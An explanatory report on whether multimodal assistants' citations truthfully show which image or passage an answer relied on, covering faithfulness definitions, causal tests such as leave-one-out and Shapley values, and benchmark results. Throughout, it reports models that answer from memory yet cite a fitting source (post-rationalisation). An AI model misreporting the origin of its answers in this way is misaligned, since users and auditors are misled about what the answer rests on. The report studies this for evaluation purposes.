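# Can multimodal models truthfully report which image or passage their answer relied on?

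## What a citation claims when the sources include images

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. AI assistants that run on such models often answer from material fetched for the question, such as web pages, scanned documents, photographs and charts. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step finds items that look relevant, the system adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer. Many of these systems also attach citations, which are markers that tie a statement in the answer to one of the fetched items. Here, a source is any item that a marker can point to, whether a passage, an image, a page scan or a marked region of one.

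Users tend to treat a citation both as a place to check a statement and as a report of where the statement came from. The companies that sell these systems differ on which of the two they promise. Google's *File search*, the documentation for a Gemini retrieval tool, describes citations as showing which parts of the documents "were used to generate the answer". Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the matching Claude feature, describes them as giving "the exact passages that support each claim". Google's wording is about what caused the answer and Anthropic's is about what the passages contain, so a citation can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in the other.

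### From question to marked answer

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant what year the Marden Street library was completed. The document store holds a photograph of the entrance, with a plaque that reads 1907, and an encyclopedia passage that gives the same year. The year may also have appeared in the model's training data. The assistant answers "1907" and cites the photograph.

Before the user asks anything, Google's tool cuts each file into chunks and turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so that chunks with similar content get similar numbers. When the user asks a question, the tool converts it in the same way and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. Solovyev and Dwivedi (2026) announced in May, in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*, that the tool now processes images and text together, so a typed question can retrieve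 the photograph itself without relying on its filename.

The contents of the store vary. *CrossModalQA* (2026) describes multimodal RAG over text passages, standalone images and images paired with text. For scanned documents, the survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) distinguishes systems that treat each page as a picture from hybrids that pair the picture with machine-read text or with a description written by another model. If a hybrid passes both the picture and the text to the answering model, a marker that names the page does not show which of them the fact came from.

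The markers come in several forms. *MCITEBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 questions from academic papers. Each question comes with five items, a mix of real evidence and distractors from the same paper. The model has to attach citations to each sentence of its answer, citing passages by a bracketed number and figures and tables by the number in their captions. Google's tool can return a page number, or an identifier that lets a developer download the exact image. The most precise format is a box. In *VISA* (2024), the model returns an answer, the identifier of the most relevant document and the coordinates of two corners, which the system uses to draw the box on a screenshot of the page. In the library example, such a system could draw a box around the plaque instead of citing the whole of "image 1".

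Some systems cannot cite a picture. Anthropic's citation feature handles only text, so a scan without extractable text is not citable. If Claude read the year off the photograph, it could still cite only the encyclopedia passage for 1907. OpenAI's web search returns images separately from the written message. Its documentation also distinguishes inline citations, which show only the most relevant references, from the often longer list of every page the model consulted. A page on that list may have shaped the answer without being cited inline.

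Research has also concentrated on text. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 96% dealt with citing text. Their search dates from February 2025, before much of the work on citing images, but this focus on text explains why so many of the available citation tests began as tests for passages.

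### Three ways of making a citation

Two identical markers can come from quite different procedures.

A system can let the model answer without any retrieved sources and then search for ones that fit the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this generate-then-retrieve in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Here the year comes from what the model learned in training, which the papers call parametric knowledge. The photograph cannot have produced the answer, because the system retrieved it only after the model had answered.

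Alternatively, the system fetches sources, the model answers with them in its context, and a separate step adds the markers. The photograph may then have contributed to the answer. But the separate step typically picks a marker by how well each candidate source fits the finished sentence, and the plaque and the encyclopedia passage both fit "1907". Wallat and colleagues describe citations added afterwards, under either procedure, as "unfaithful to the model by design". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) add in *Cited but Unused* that a citation chosen after the answer exists agrees with it by construction, so a checker that looks for agreement will pass the citation wherever the answer came from.

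Some methods that add citations after the answer is written use more evidence than how well a source matches the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that analyse the model's hidden states or attention patterns, which are internal traces of how it processed the input. Researchers still have to show that these traces reveal what decided the answer.

The remaining option is to have the model write the answer and its markers in one pass. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. When the model reaches the marker after "1907", the internal state that led to "1907" is still available, so the marker could reflect it. But it doesn't have to, because the model predicts the marker like any other piece of text and can do so by finding a source that resembles the sentence.

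van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one text model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what drives the prediction. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. In one example the question concerns the capital of Uganda. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing, although the question's wording was the same in both runs. The state at the answer word itself was not among the strongest drivers. van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in question and document, and that it can run in parallel to answering. That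 is one small model reading one short document at a time, and they did not map the circuit that produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this suggests.

Image citations can fail in a way that the user can sometimes see. *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match a number correctly but draw the bounding box around a region from an entirely different context. The paper's own system crops the page step by step, then generates the answer and box together from the final crop. This improves on picking the box later because the answer and box share the same input, but the model can still draw on memory, whatever the crop contains.

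Outsiders also can't easily tell which procedure a product follows. Wallat and colleagues studied Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. Under Cohere's template, the model predicts which documents are relevant, then which ones to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer with them. The user sees only the cited answer. Wallat and colleagues still class this as direct citing, even though the model drafts the answer before adding any citation markers, and they expected it to be more faithful than citations from a separate search.

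*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations after a draft (post-hoc citation) on four text datasets. Human raters judged every claim properly supported in 78% of the responses with post-hoc citations, against 69% of those cited during writing, and the paper recommends post-hoc citation as the default for high-stakes uses. Its measures cover whether citations match a reference list and support the claims, but not whether the source influenced the answer. On one of the datasets, the post-hoc systems added citations to ready-made claims that no model had derived from any source, so there was no influence to report. The recommendation makes sense for users who want to check an answer, but post-hoc citation is the least suitable of these procedures for finding out where the answer came from.

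### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues give a definition that separates the two demands. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system fetched, *s* a statement in the answer and *a* the document that the marker names. The citation is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* causally affected *s*.

Support means that the content of the source backs the statement. Anyone with the source and the sentence can judge it, without access to the model. Reliance, the causal condition, means that the source influenced the statement, and it shows in what happens when someone changes the source or withholds it. (Influence comes in degrees, and two sources can make each other redundant, so the condition needs more precision before anyone can measure it.)

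Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites it, the model is right for the right reason. If it answered from memory and cites document 1 because that document agrees, it is right for the wrong reason. If it answered from memory and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is wrong. A reader can catch this last error by opening document 2, but can't distinguish the first two cases from the output because the text is the same. Wallat and colleagues also allow for a reverse failure, in which the model did use the cited document but the document does not contain the statement.

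Post-rationalisation is when a model answers from memory and then attaches a source that seems to fit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) write in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that the citation goes "to whatever passage looks close enough". This can happen even when the model generates the answer and the citation marker in a single pass, since the answer may be settled before the sources have any influence.

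Papers use these terms differently. Some use "faithfulness" to mean only that the document supports the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it backs an output and contributive if it influenced the output, but by contributive sources they mainly mean training data. In their terms, an answer from memory has contributive sources in the training set, but a RAG citation marker cannot name them because it can only point to what the system retrieved. Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a faithful model answers from memory, it should cite itself or leave the citation out.

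### What could have produced "1907"

The assistant cited the photograph, and the plaque supports the answer. That much holds in every row below.

| What produced the year | Is the citation of the photograph faithful? |
|---|---|
| The model read the plaque | Yes |
| The model took the year from the encyclopedia passage | No: the photograph supports the answer but did not influence it |
| The model had the year from memory | No: this is post-rationalisation |
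| The model recognised the building in the photograph, and memory supplied the year | Only in part: the picture had an influence, but the plaque had none |
| The plaque and the passage both contributed, and either would have been enough | Depends on how one counts redundant sources |

The building-recognition row describes a problem specific to images. The model may recognize the building in a photograph and recall its date from memory. Removing the photograph may then change the answer, which looks like reliance, even though the model never read the date in the image. A box around the plaque would be a false citation, though a marker for the whole image would not be false in quite the same way. Captions cause a similar problem. If the photograph came with text that mentions 1907, the model may have used that text rather than the image itself.

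The presence of a citation marker does not help to tell the rows apart. Abbas and colleagues tested six text models by replacing facts in the passages with false ones. They identified an answer as coming from memory if it kept the original value. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, within a few percentage points of each model's rate for claims from the passages.

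An unfaithful citation harms some users more than others. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot help confirm a claim that the model did not derive from it, even if the two agree. That seems too strong for a user who opens the cited photograph, since the plaque shows 1907 however the model got the date. The harm is to users who do not open the photograph, and to anyone who concludes from the citation that the assistant reads plaques, since the model's memory may disagree with the plaque on the next building.

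### True and honest attribution

A citation can be false without being dishonest. It is true if the answer relied on the source it names, as when the marker names a photograph that did influence the answer. It is honest if it matches whatever information about the answer's origin is available to the model when it writes the marker. A model with no such usable information can cite the wrong source without concealing anything. This would be the case in the parallel process that van Dort and Heuss describe, where the marker follows from a matched name but the year comes from somewhere else.

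Models sometimes have some of this information. When Abbas and colleagues planted false values in the passages, the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the passage's value in about a quarter of its records, but also gave the value it had from training and objected that the source looked wrong. To do that, a model has to distinguish what it read from what it learned in training. But the values conflicted in those records. In the library case, the plaque, the passage and the model's memory all give 1907, so there is no conflict to show which source a value came from.

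Calling a citation dishonest therefore takes more evidence than calling it false, such as signs that the model had the right origin available and reported another. A citation can also be true by luck. A model that always cites the first image in its input will be right whenever it took its answer from the plaque in that image.

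## Deciding what counts as relying on a source

Suppose an auditor deletes the photograph of the Marden Street library and the model still answers "1907". The auditor concludes that the answer did not rely on the photograph. A colleague gives the model only the photograph, gets "1907" again, and concludes that the answer did rely on it. Both ran their tests correctly, but they mean different things by "relied on", and more testing won't resolve their disagreement until they choose one meaning.

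### Necessity and sufficiency

A source is necessary for an answer if the answer changes when the source is gone. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that source alone. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turned both ideas into scores. They wanted to know whether models name the right factors when they explain a decision, such as which financial adviser suits a client. Let *M* be the model, *x* the original input and *y* the original decision. For a factor *f*,

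- the necessity score is the share of runs in which *M* gives something other than *y* after the researchers change *f* and leave the rest of *x* alone;
- the sufficiency score is the share of runs in which *M* still gives *y* after they keep *f* and remove the other changeable information.

The scores often rank the same factors differently. In the adviser task, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean the same order. Researchers therefore have to choose between the scores, and many choose necessity without much discussion. For example, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts a piece of text as an influence if removing it would substantially affect the output.

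A source can pass a sufficiency test without being used if the model already remembers the answer. If the model would answer "1907" with no sources, it will also do so when given only the photograph, so the photograph passes even if it had no effect on the answer. An older definition by Judea Pearl avoids this problem. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) describes Pearl's probability of sufficiency as the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in cases where both were absent. For citations, this means first asking the question with no sources to see what the model answers.

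With one image and one text, there are four possible outcomes. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, compare the answer that a model gives from each input alone with the answer it gives from both:

- image alone: only the image reproduces the joint answer;
- text alone: only the text does;
- either alone: each input reproduces it;
- neither alone: the model needs both.

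They use the rule to check models' own accounts of their inputs, which often overstate how sufficient a single input is. The rule's result depends on the model as well as the inputs. Even when an image and a text carry the same information, the result can be "text alone" because the model reads text better.

The rule does not include a run without sources, so it classifies an answer from memory as "either alone". The auditor needs that run to tell whether the model answered from memory or had two sources that each give the year.

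### Three cases in numbers

The invented probabilities below give the chance that the model answers "1907" under each condition. In the redundant case, the plaque and the encyclopedia passage both state the year, which the model did not learn in training. In the memory case, the model learned the year in training. In the joint case, the plaque reads "Completed ten years after the great fire" and the passage dates the fire to 1897, so the model has to combine them.

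| Case | No source | Photograph only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Memory | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Joint | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The simplest score is the leave-one-out drop, which is the probability with both sources minus the probability with one removed. In the redundant case, removing the photograph leaves the passage, so the photograph's drop is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. The passage's drop is the same.

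The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the sources are the players. They enter the model's input one at a time, and each source's value is its average gain over all the orders in which they could enter. Two sources have only two orders. If the photograph enters first, it raises the probability from "no source" to "photograph only". If it enters after the passage, it raises the probability from "passage only" to "both". Its value is therefore

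½ × [(photograph only − no source) + (both − passage only)].

In the redundant case that is ½ × [(0.90 − 0.10) + (0.92 − 0.90)] = ½ × (0.80 + 0.02) = 0.41.

| Case | Drop: photograph | Drop: passage | Shapley: photograph | Shapley: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Memory | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Joint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The two Shapley values in each row always add up to the total rise from no source to both sources, which is 0.82 in the redundant case, 0.03 in the memory case and 0.85 in the joint case.

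Leave-one-out scores are nearly the same in the redundant and memory cases, although the sources supplied the year in the redundant case and almost nothing in the memory case. Shapley values separate those two cases easily, but they are nearly the same for redundant sources (0.41) and joint ones (0.425), although losing one source barely matters in the redundant case and ruins the answer in the joint case. An auditor who publishes only one number per source therefore hides one of these differences, whichever method they use. With two sources, it is better to publish all four probabilities of the answer (with both sources, with each one alone, and with neither).

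That gets expensive as the sources multiply. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula for *p* players:

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other players, |*S*| is the number of players in it, and *v*(*S*) is what that set achieves, here the probability of the answer. The factorials weight each set by how often it comes before *j* in a random order. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets, and each subset needs a run. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore treats the calculation as feasible only for a few documents. It also notes that documents fetched for one question tend to overlap, which is when the leave-one-out drop, which needs fewer runs, misleads.

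*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model's ratings of how well each source supports the points in the answer, and gives more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. A passage that the answering model ignored could still score highly, so a score with Shapley in its name doesn't necessarily measure reliance.

### How often sources repeat each other

Real documents often state the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long PDFs from an existing benchmark, which marks where in the document the evidence for each answer lies. In 19.5% of the questions in the test sample, an exact copy of a needed fact appeared outside the marked location. Claude did the labelling, and two human reviewers who rechecked a subset found copies it had missed, which suggests a rate closer to a third. About half of the affected questions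 had a copy in another modality, typically a sentence restating a value from a chart. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they affected 54% of questions, compared with 4% for tutorial slides.

They then covered evidence with gray boxes (or, for one text-only model, replaced the lines with a "masked" label) on inputs that they knew contained a copy. Across four models, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the marked evidence, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had found. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, someone who covered only one region would conclude that the evidence was unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact. These figures rest on only 25 to 32 answers per model, from documents chosen for having copies, but the gap is large in all four models.

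Covering one region shows whether the answer depends on that region, while covering every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on finding the fact somewhere in the document. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read.

### Choices to make before the test

An auditor has to decide what to remove, what to replace it with and what counts as the same answer, and each choice can change whether the auditor concludes that the model relied on a source.

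An auditor should remove only what the citation points to. Javadov and colleagues mostly withhold a whole modality, which suits a claim like "the answer came from the image". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for scoring parts of a text input, mainly sentences, though the parts can be anything from a word to a document. If the assistant drew a box around the library's plaque, the auditor should cover the plaque and leave the building visible. A model that recognised the building will still answer "1907", which shows that it did not need the plaque. Deleting the whole photograph would not reveal this, because it would remove the building too.

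The label "text" can also cover more than it seems to. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-player Shapley formula to divide credit between image and text, but its "text" is the user's whole prompt, including the question. The text's share would therefore be a poor measure of how much an answer relied on a retrieved passage.

The auditor can delete a source or replace it with something else. *ContextCite* deletes the source and describes this as a design choice. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces it with padding, filler that keeps the input the same length. Any replacement can itself affect the answer. In the masking experiments on long PDFs, gray boxes over random lines changed 3.7% to 10.1% of answers, so an auditor should run the same random-masking control before attributing a change to the missing fact.

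Pawar and colleagues compared several replacements. For two Claude models, the factor the model ranked first had a necessity score of 0.62 when the researchers swapped its value for the most different valid one, and 0.53 when they blanked it. In a separate task, models rated prompts for risk. When the researchers replaced the risky segment the model ranked first with another expression of the same risk, the rating still changed in about 31% of runs. Some apparent reliance on content may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

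In the library example, the auditor could also edit the plaque to read 1912. This is a different test, of whether the model follows the plaque when it conflicts with the model's memory. A model that can recall 1907 without the plaque may still answer 1912 when shown the edited one.

It is easy to tell whether two answers are the same when they are years, but harder for almost everything else. Javadov and colleagues require an exact match, or identical sets when the answer is a list. When they required only 75% overlap for lists of film genres, the median share of answers that changed after they restored a missing input fell from 70.1% to 62.9%. Pawar and colleagues also use a strict standard, counting a one-point move on a five-point risk scale as a change.

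Using probabilities removes the need for a matching rule, but the result then depends on the scale. *ContextCite* uses the logarithm of the probability, which measures ratios. In one analysis, a source counts as relevant only if leaving it out at least halves or doubles the chance of the same response. On that scale, the rise from 0.05 to 0.10 in the joint case is as large as a rise from 0.45 to 0.90, although at 0.10 the model still gives some other answer 90% of the time. Logarithms also change the Shapley values to 1.11 for each redundant source and 1.45 for each joint source (in natural logarithms), whereas the two cases looked alike on plain probabilities. An auditor can therefore get a preferred conclusion by choosing the scale after seeing the results.

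### Is there a fact about which source the model used?

Someone could object that if the model would have answered "1907" from either source, there is no fact about whether it used the photograph.

On David Lewis's theory of causation, an event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates one difficulty with two assassins. One shoots and kills a dictator, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The death did not depend on the first assassin, since the second would have fired otherwise, but the first plainly caused it. Lewis distinguished this case, called preemption, from symmetrical overdetermination, where both processes run to the end. He thought we have no clear judgements about symmetrical cases. If he was right, a citation that names one of two symmetrical sources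 can't be wrong about which one the model used.

The objection works only against symmetrical cases. A model that copied the year from the passage and hardly processed the plaque is more like the first assassin, and there is a fact about what it used. But this case and a symmetrical one can produce the same four probabilities, so those numbers can't show which source the model used or whether there is a fact of the matter.

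One reply is to report every sufficient source rather than a single one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes a similar case about components inside neural networks. If two children throw rocks that hit a bottle together, neither rock was necessary, so removing one cause at a time will identify neither. Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them, and testing combinations. For sources, this means counting the photograph if the model stops giving the answer when it is removed, or gives the answer when it is added to an empty input.

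A source can also get partial credit. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility for each cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives it as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other votes have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter's degree is 1. If the auditor treats "1907" as an answer that the model either gives or doesn't, each redundant source gets 1/2, because the other has to be removed before the answer depends on it. Each joint source gets 1. The measure therefore distinguishes redundant sources from joint ones, whereas Shapley values on plain probabilities are nearly the same for both.

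Halpern stresses that such verdicts depend on how the situation is modeled. In the memory case, an auditor who lists only the photograph and the passage as possible causes will give each a degree of 0. If the auditor adds memory as a third cause, and each of the three is enough by itself, each gets 1/3. The auditor can't settle this by experiment, because nobody can remove the model's memory for one run and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

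Reporting every sufficient source also requires finding them all. The automatic detector in *One Fact, Many Places* found 55% of the pages that had a copy, and 68% of the pages it flagged had one.

The other reply is to look inside the model. van Dort and Heuss argue that input and output alone can never establish faithfulness. They are right about redundant sources, and tracing the year through the network might settle a case of preemption. But necessity and sufficiency differ inside the model too. In the Llama model van Dort and Heuss studied, corrupting a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Mueller also describes backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main ones. For now, reporting all the sufficient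 sources is the more practical reply, and the only one open to an auditor who can't see inside the product.

### What a truthful report would say

In the redundant case, a truthful model would report that the photograph and the passage each give 1907 and that either would have been enough. Citing only the photograph is fair if the marker means that the source is enough to support the answer, but false if it means that the answer depended on the photograph.

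In the memory case, the report should be that the model would have given 1907 without any sources and that both sources agree. It should not claim that the model ignored them. The probability of 0.90 with no source shows that the model did not need the plaque, but it may still have read the year there when the photograph was present.

In the joint case, the report has to name both sources and explain that the year comes from combining them. A marker for the photograph alone would be wrong even as a claim of support, because the plaque gives no year. Two bare markers after "1907" would be accurate but identical to the two markers in the redundant case, so the user could not tell whether the answer would still be supported if one source were wrong.

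## Checking whether the cited image or passage supports the answer

The easiest way to test a citation is to check whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. This requires only the answer and the cited items, so an auditor can do it from saved logs without access to the answering model. A citation that fails this test is unfaithful, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

An auditor can check a few answers by hand. For thousands, researchers either ask a second model to judge whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, or compare the citations with a list of correct sources that people prepared. A model can score well on one method and poorly on the other.

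### How the scores work

MCiteBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, uses both methods. Three of its scores come from the judge:

- citation recall: how far the cited sources together support a sentence (0 for no support, 0.5 for partial, 1 for full);
- citation precision: whether each cited source is relevant to the sentence (0 or 1), averaged over the sentence's citations;
- citation F1: recall *R* and precision *P* combined as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either of them is low.

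Two more come from the list, and pool all the citations in an answer:

- source F1: the same formula, where *P* is the share of cited sources that are on the list and *R* is the share of listed sources that the answer cites;
- source exact match: 1 if the answer cites exactly the listed sources, otherwise 0.

Suppose a user asks when the Marden Street library was completed and who designed it. The system retrieves five sources: a photograph of a plaque showing the completion year (1), an encyclopedia passage giving the same year (2), a biography of the architect (3), a street map (4) and a picture of the reading room (5). The list of correct sources contains 1 and 3. The model answers, "The library was completed in 1907 [2]. Elena Marsh designed it [3][4]."

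| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| Citation precision | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Citation F1 | 2 × 1.00 × 0.75 / 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Source F1 | *P* = 1/3, *R* = 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Source exact match | {2, 3, 4} is not {1, 3} | 0 |

Citing the street map is a mistake. The encyclopedia passage gives the year, so citing it isn't a mistake, and that citation lowers the source scores only because whoever wrote the list chose the photograph.

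Papers also disagree about what citation precision means. *MMLONGCITE* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts a citation as correct only if a sentence's cited sources together support the sentence and no longer do so when the judge removes that citation. If the model had cited both the photograph and the encyclopedia for 1907, both citations would score 0, because either source is enough without the other. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, both would score 1. Zhou and colleagues tell models to cite a minimum sufficient set, so the penalty is deliberate, but it lowers the score of an answer that reports all its redundant sources. Because the rules differ, scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

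For boxes, Zhao and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by the model's box and a reference box by the total area the two cover. Suppose the plaque takes up 200 × 100 pixels. A box of the right size but half a width too far to the right shares 10,000 pixels with the reference, and the two together cover 30,000, so the IoU is 0.33. A box around the whole photograph, at 1,000 × 800 pixels, contains the plaque but scores only 20,000 / 800,000 = 0.025. Because IoU measures only location, a perfect box around a second copy of the year elsewhere on the page would score 0.

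### Scores from early 2025

MCiteBench appeared in March 2025. Its 3,000 questions concern 1,749 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The papers became public in November 2024, after the training data of the tested models ended, which makes it hard to answer from memory. Two thousand "explanation" questions come from reviewers' comments on the papers. The papers' authors had replied to those comments, and annotators traced the passages, figures and tables that the replies mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other thousand, called "locating" questions, which ask for a single fact. GPT-4o was also the strongest model that Hu and colleagues tested:

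| Question type | Citation F1 | Source F1 | Source exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, one correct source | 84.24 | 56.82 | 24.50 |
| Explanation, several correct sources | 89.19 | 67.56 | 21.27 |
| Locating, one correct source | 91.45 | 85.74 | 69.45 |

The exact-match score of 24.50 seems to come mostly from citing extra items alongside the correct source. This is a milder fault than the one Hu and colleagues infer, which is that even the best models struggle to cite the evidence that answers the question. When there is one correct source, an answer that cites it plus one extra item gets a source F1 of 0.67, and more extras lower that further. If the published source F1 of 56.82 is an average over answers, at least 48% of the answers must have cited the correct source along with something else, which would account for most of the misses. Some of those extras may be legitimate,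 since a long answer can need a second source for its second sentence. Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, beat GPT-4o on exact match with 35.36, but its citation F1 was only 58.46.

The models also did better with text than with pictures. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues showed them a question and five sources and asked which source would help most. GPT-4o picked the right one 73% of the time when it was a passage, 55% when it was a table and 52% when it was a figure, where guessing would give 20%. The model wrote no answer in this test, so the scores measure how well it finds evidence rather than how it cites. Most models' citations showed a similar pattern, though. On questions with two correct sources, they matched the correct pair more often when both sources were passages. One model's attention maps also showed more attention to text.

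In *MAVIS*, Song, Park and Kim (2026) found a wider gap on everyday questions. They collected 157,000 question-answer pairs from Reddit posts with pictures, such as a photograph of a metal gear assembly and a question about its purpose. A model split each answer into separate facts, and the researchers searched the web for passages and images that support each fact. Smaller models then filtered the results, but not very accurately, so the fact-level citations in the full set are rough. The scores below come from 1,000 pairs that human annotators checked.

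Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the questions from five retrieved documents. Their groundedness (an F1 much like citation F1) ranged from 66.7 to 79.1 when all five documents were text, and from 17.0 to 53.1 when all five were images. When the documents included both text and images, the average precision of image citations fell from 46.9 to 26.8, while that of text citations fell from 75.2 to 71.9.

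Part of this gap could come from the documents, because a picture found by a web search may contain fewer of the facts that a long answer needs. But Song and colleagues also had the models write down what each document contained before seeing the user's question or picture. With this step, the precision of image citations in the mixed setting rose from 26.8 to 56.0, although the judge still checked them against the original images. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models tend to see in an image what the question leads them to expect.

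### Newer models and longer inputs

The only later MCiteBench scores in this report's sources are for *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), a method that uses a model's attention to choose which sources to cite, so they don't show how newer models cite on their own. The method scores 82.09 on exact match for locating questions, compared with 69.45 for GPT-4o, but does worse than GPT-4o on explanation questions with several correct sources.

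Zhou and colleagues test newer models on a harder task. They built 2,280 examples from eight existing datasets, containing page scans, photographs, mixed images and text, or video frames. Inputs can be up to 128,000 tokens long (tokens are the small units in which models process text and images). Their paper now covers 28 models, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose interfaces did not accept enough images per request. In the table, the first number is citation F1 and the second is answer correctness. "Visual grounding" means finding one relevant item among many images.

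| Model | Long documents | Several sources | Visual grounding | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 / 81 | 84 / 86 | 75 / 87 | 72 / 85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 71 / 72 | 81 / 78 | 67 / 75 | 57 / 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open, older) | 29 / 46 | 33 / 53 | 18 / 51 | 39 / 68 |

The best models now cite long visual material fairly well. For the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a correct answer is weak evidence that the citations are good, and the gap between correctness and citation quality grows with input length. Between the shortest and longest inputs with several sources, it lost 35 points of citation F1 but only about 5 points of correctness, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3 Pro held up better, though it lost 21 points of citation F1 on visual grounding.

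Stitching pages into one image also makes citations worse. When Zhou and colleagues combined 16 document images this way, Gemini's citation F1 on one dataset fell from 87 to 64. Letting a model reason before it answers can improve the answer but worsen the citations. On long documents, reasoning raised MiMo-VL-7B-RL's correctness from 55 to 62 but lowered its citation recall from 46 to 33. GLM-4.6V improved on both, so the effect may depend on how the model was trained.

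To see what goes wrong, annotators sorted 120 failures from each of two Qwen2.5-VL models:

| Type of failure | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| A correct source, but a wrong answer | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Wrong source and wrong answer | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Correct answer, but a wrong source | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| More than three citations in one sentence | 8.3% | 3.3% |

In the most common type of failure, the model cited the right source but gave the wrong answer. For example, one model was asked how many geographic markets in Texas belong to a major metropolitan area. It cited the right image but answered 24, when the image supports 12. The citation gets a perfect Source F1 score, and only a judge that reads the image can catch the error. In the opposite type, the answer was right but the citation was wrong. One model correctly reported that the code for "roadblock" was 524, but cited images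 2447, 2448 and 2449 when the evidence was in images 32 and 33. The material was a trial transcript, so the model may have copied the transcript's own page numbers. The remaining failures had missing or malformed citations.

Newer models also sometimes answer correctly but cite the wrong location. *CiteVQA*, a summary by vladbogo, describes a benchmark that gives credit only if the model answers correctly and cites the precise region of the page. Of 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 76.0, and the best open model scored 22.5. To decide which regions count as crucial evidence, the benchmark's makers masked them one at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. That procedure would miss a fact that appears twice in the document.

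### Where the judge goes wrong

A model that judges whether a cited image supports an answer has to read the image itself, and the answering model may have misread it. If both models misread the date on a plaque as 1901, the judge will approve the wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers, including its own, and compared 457 of its verdicts with human ones. Agreement was about 0.8 F1, but they didn't report it separately for images. To see whether GPT-4o favoured itself, they also used DeepSeek V3 as a judge, and GPT-4o still ranked first. But the scores in this comparison appear to measure answer accuracy, and DeepSeek V3 reads only text, so the comparison can't show how well GPT-4o checks whether a cited image supports an answer.

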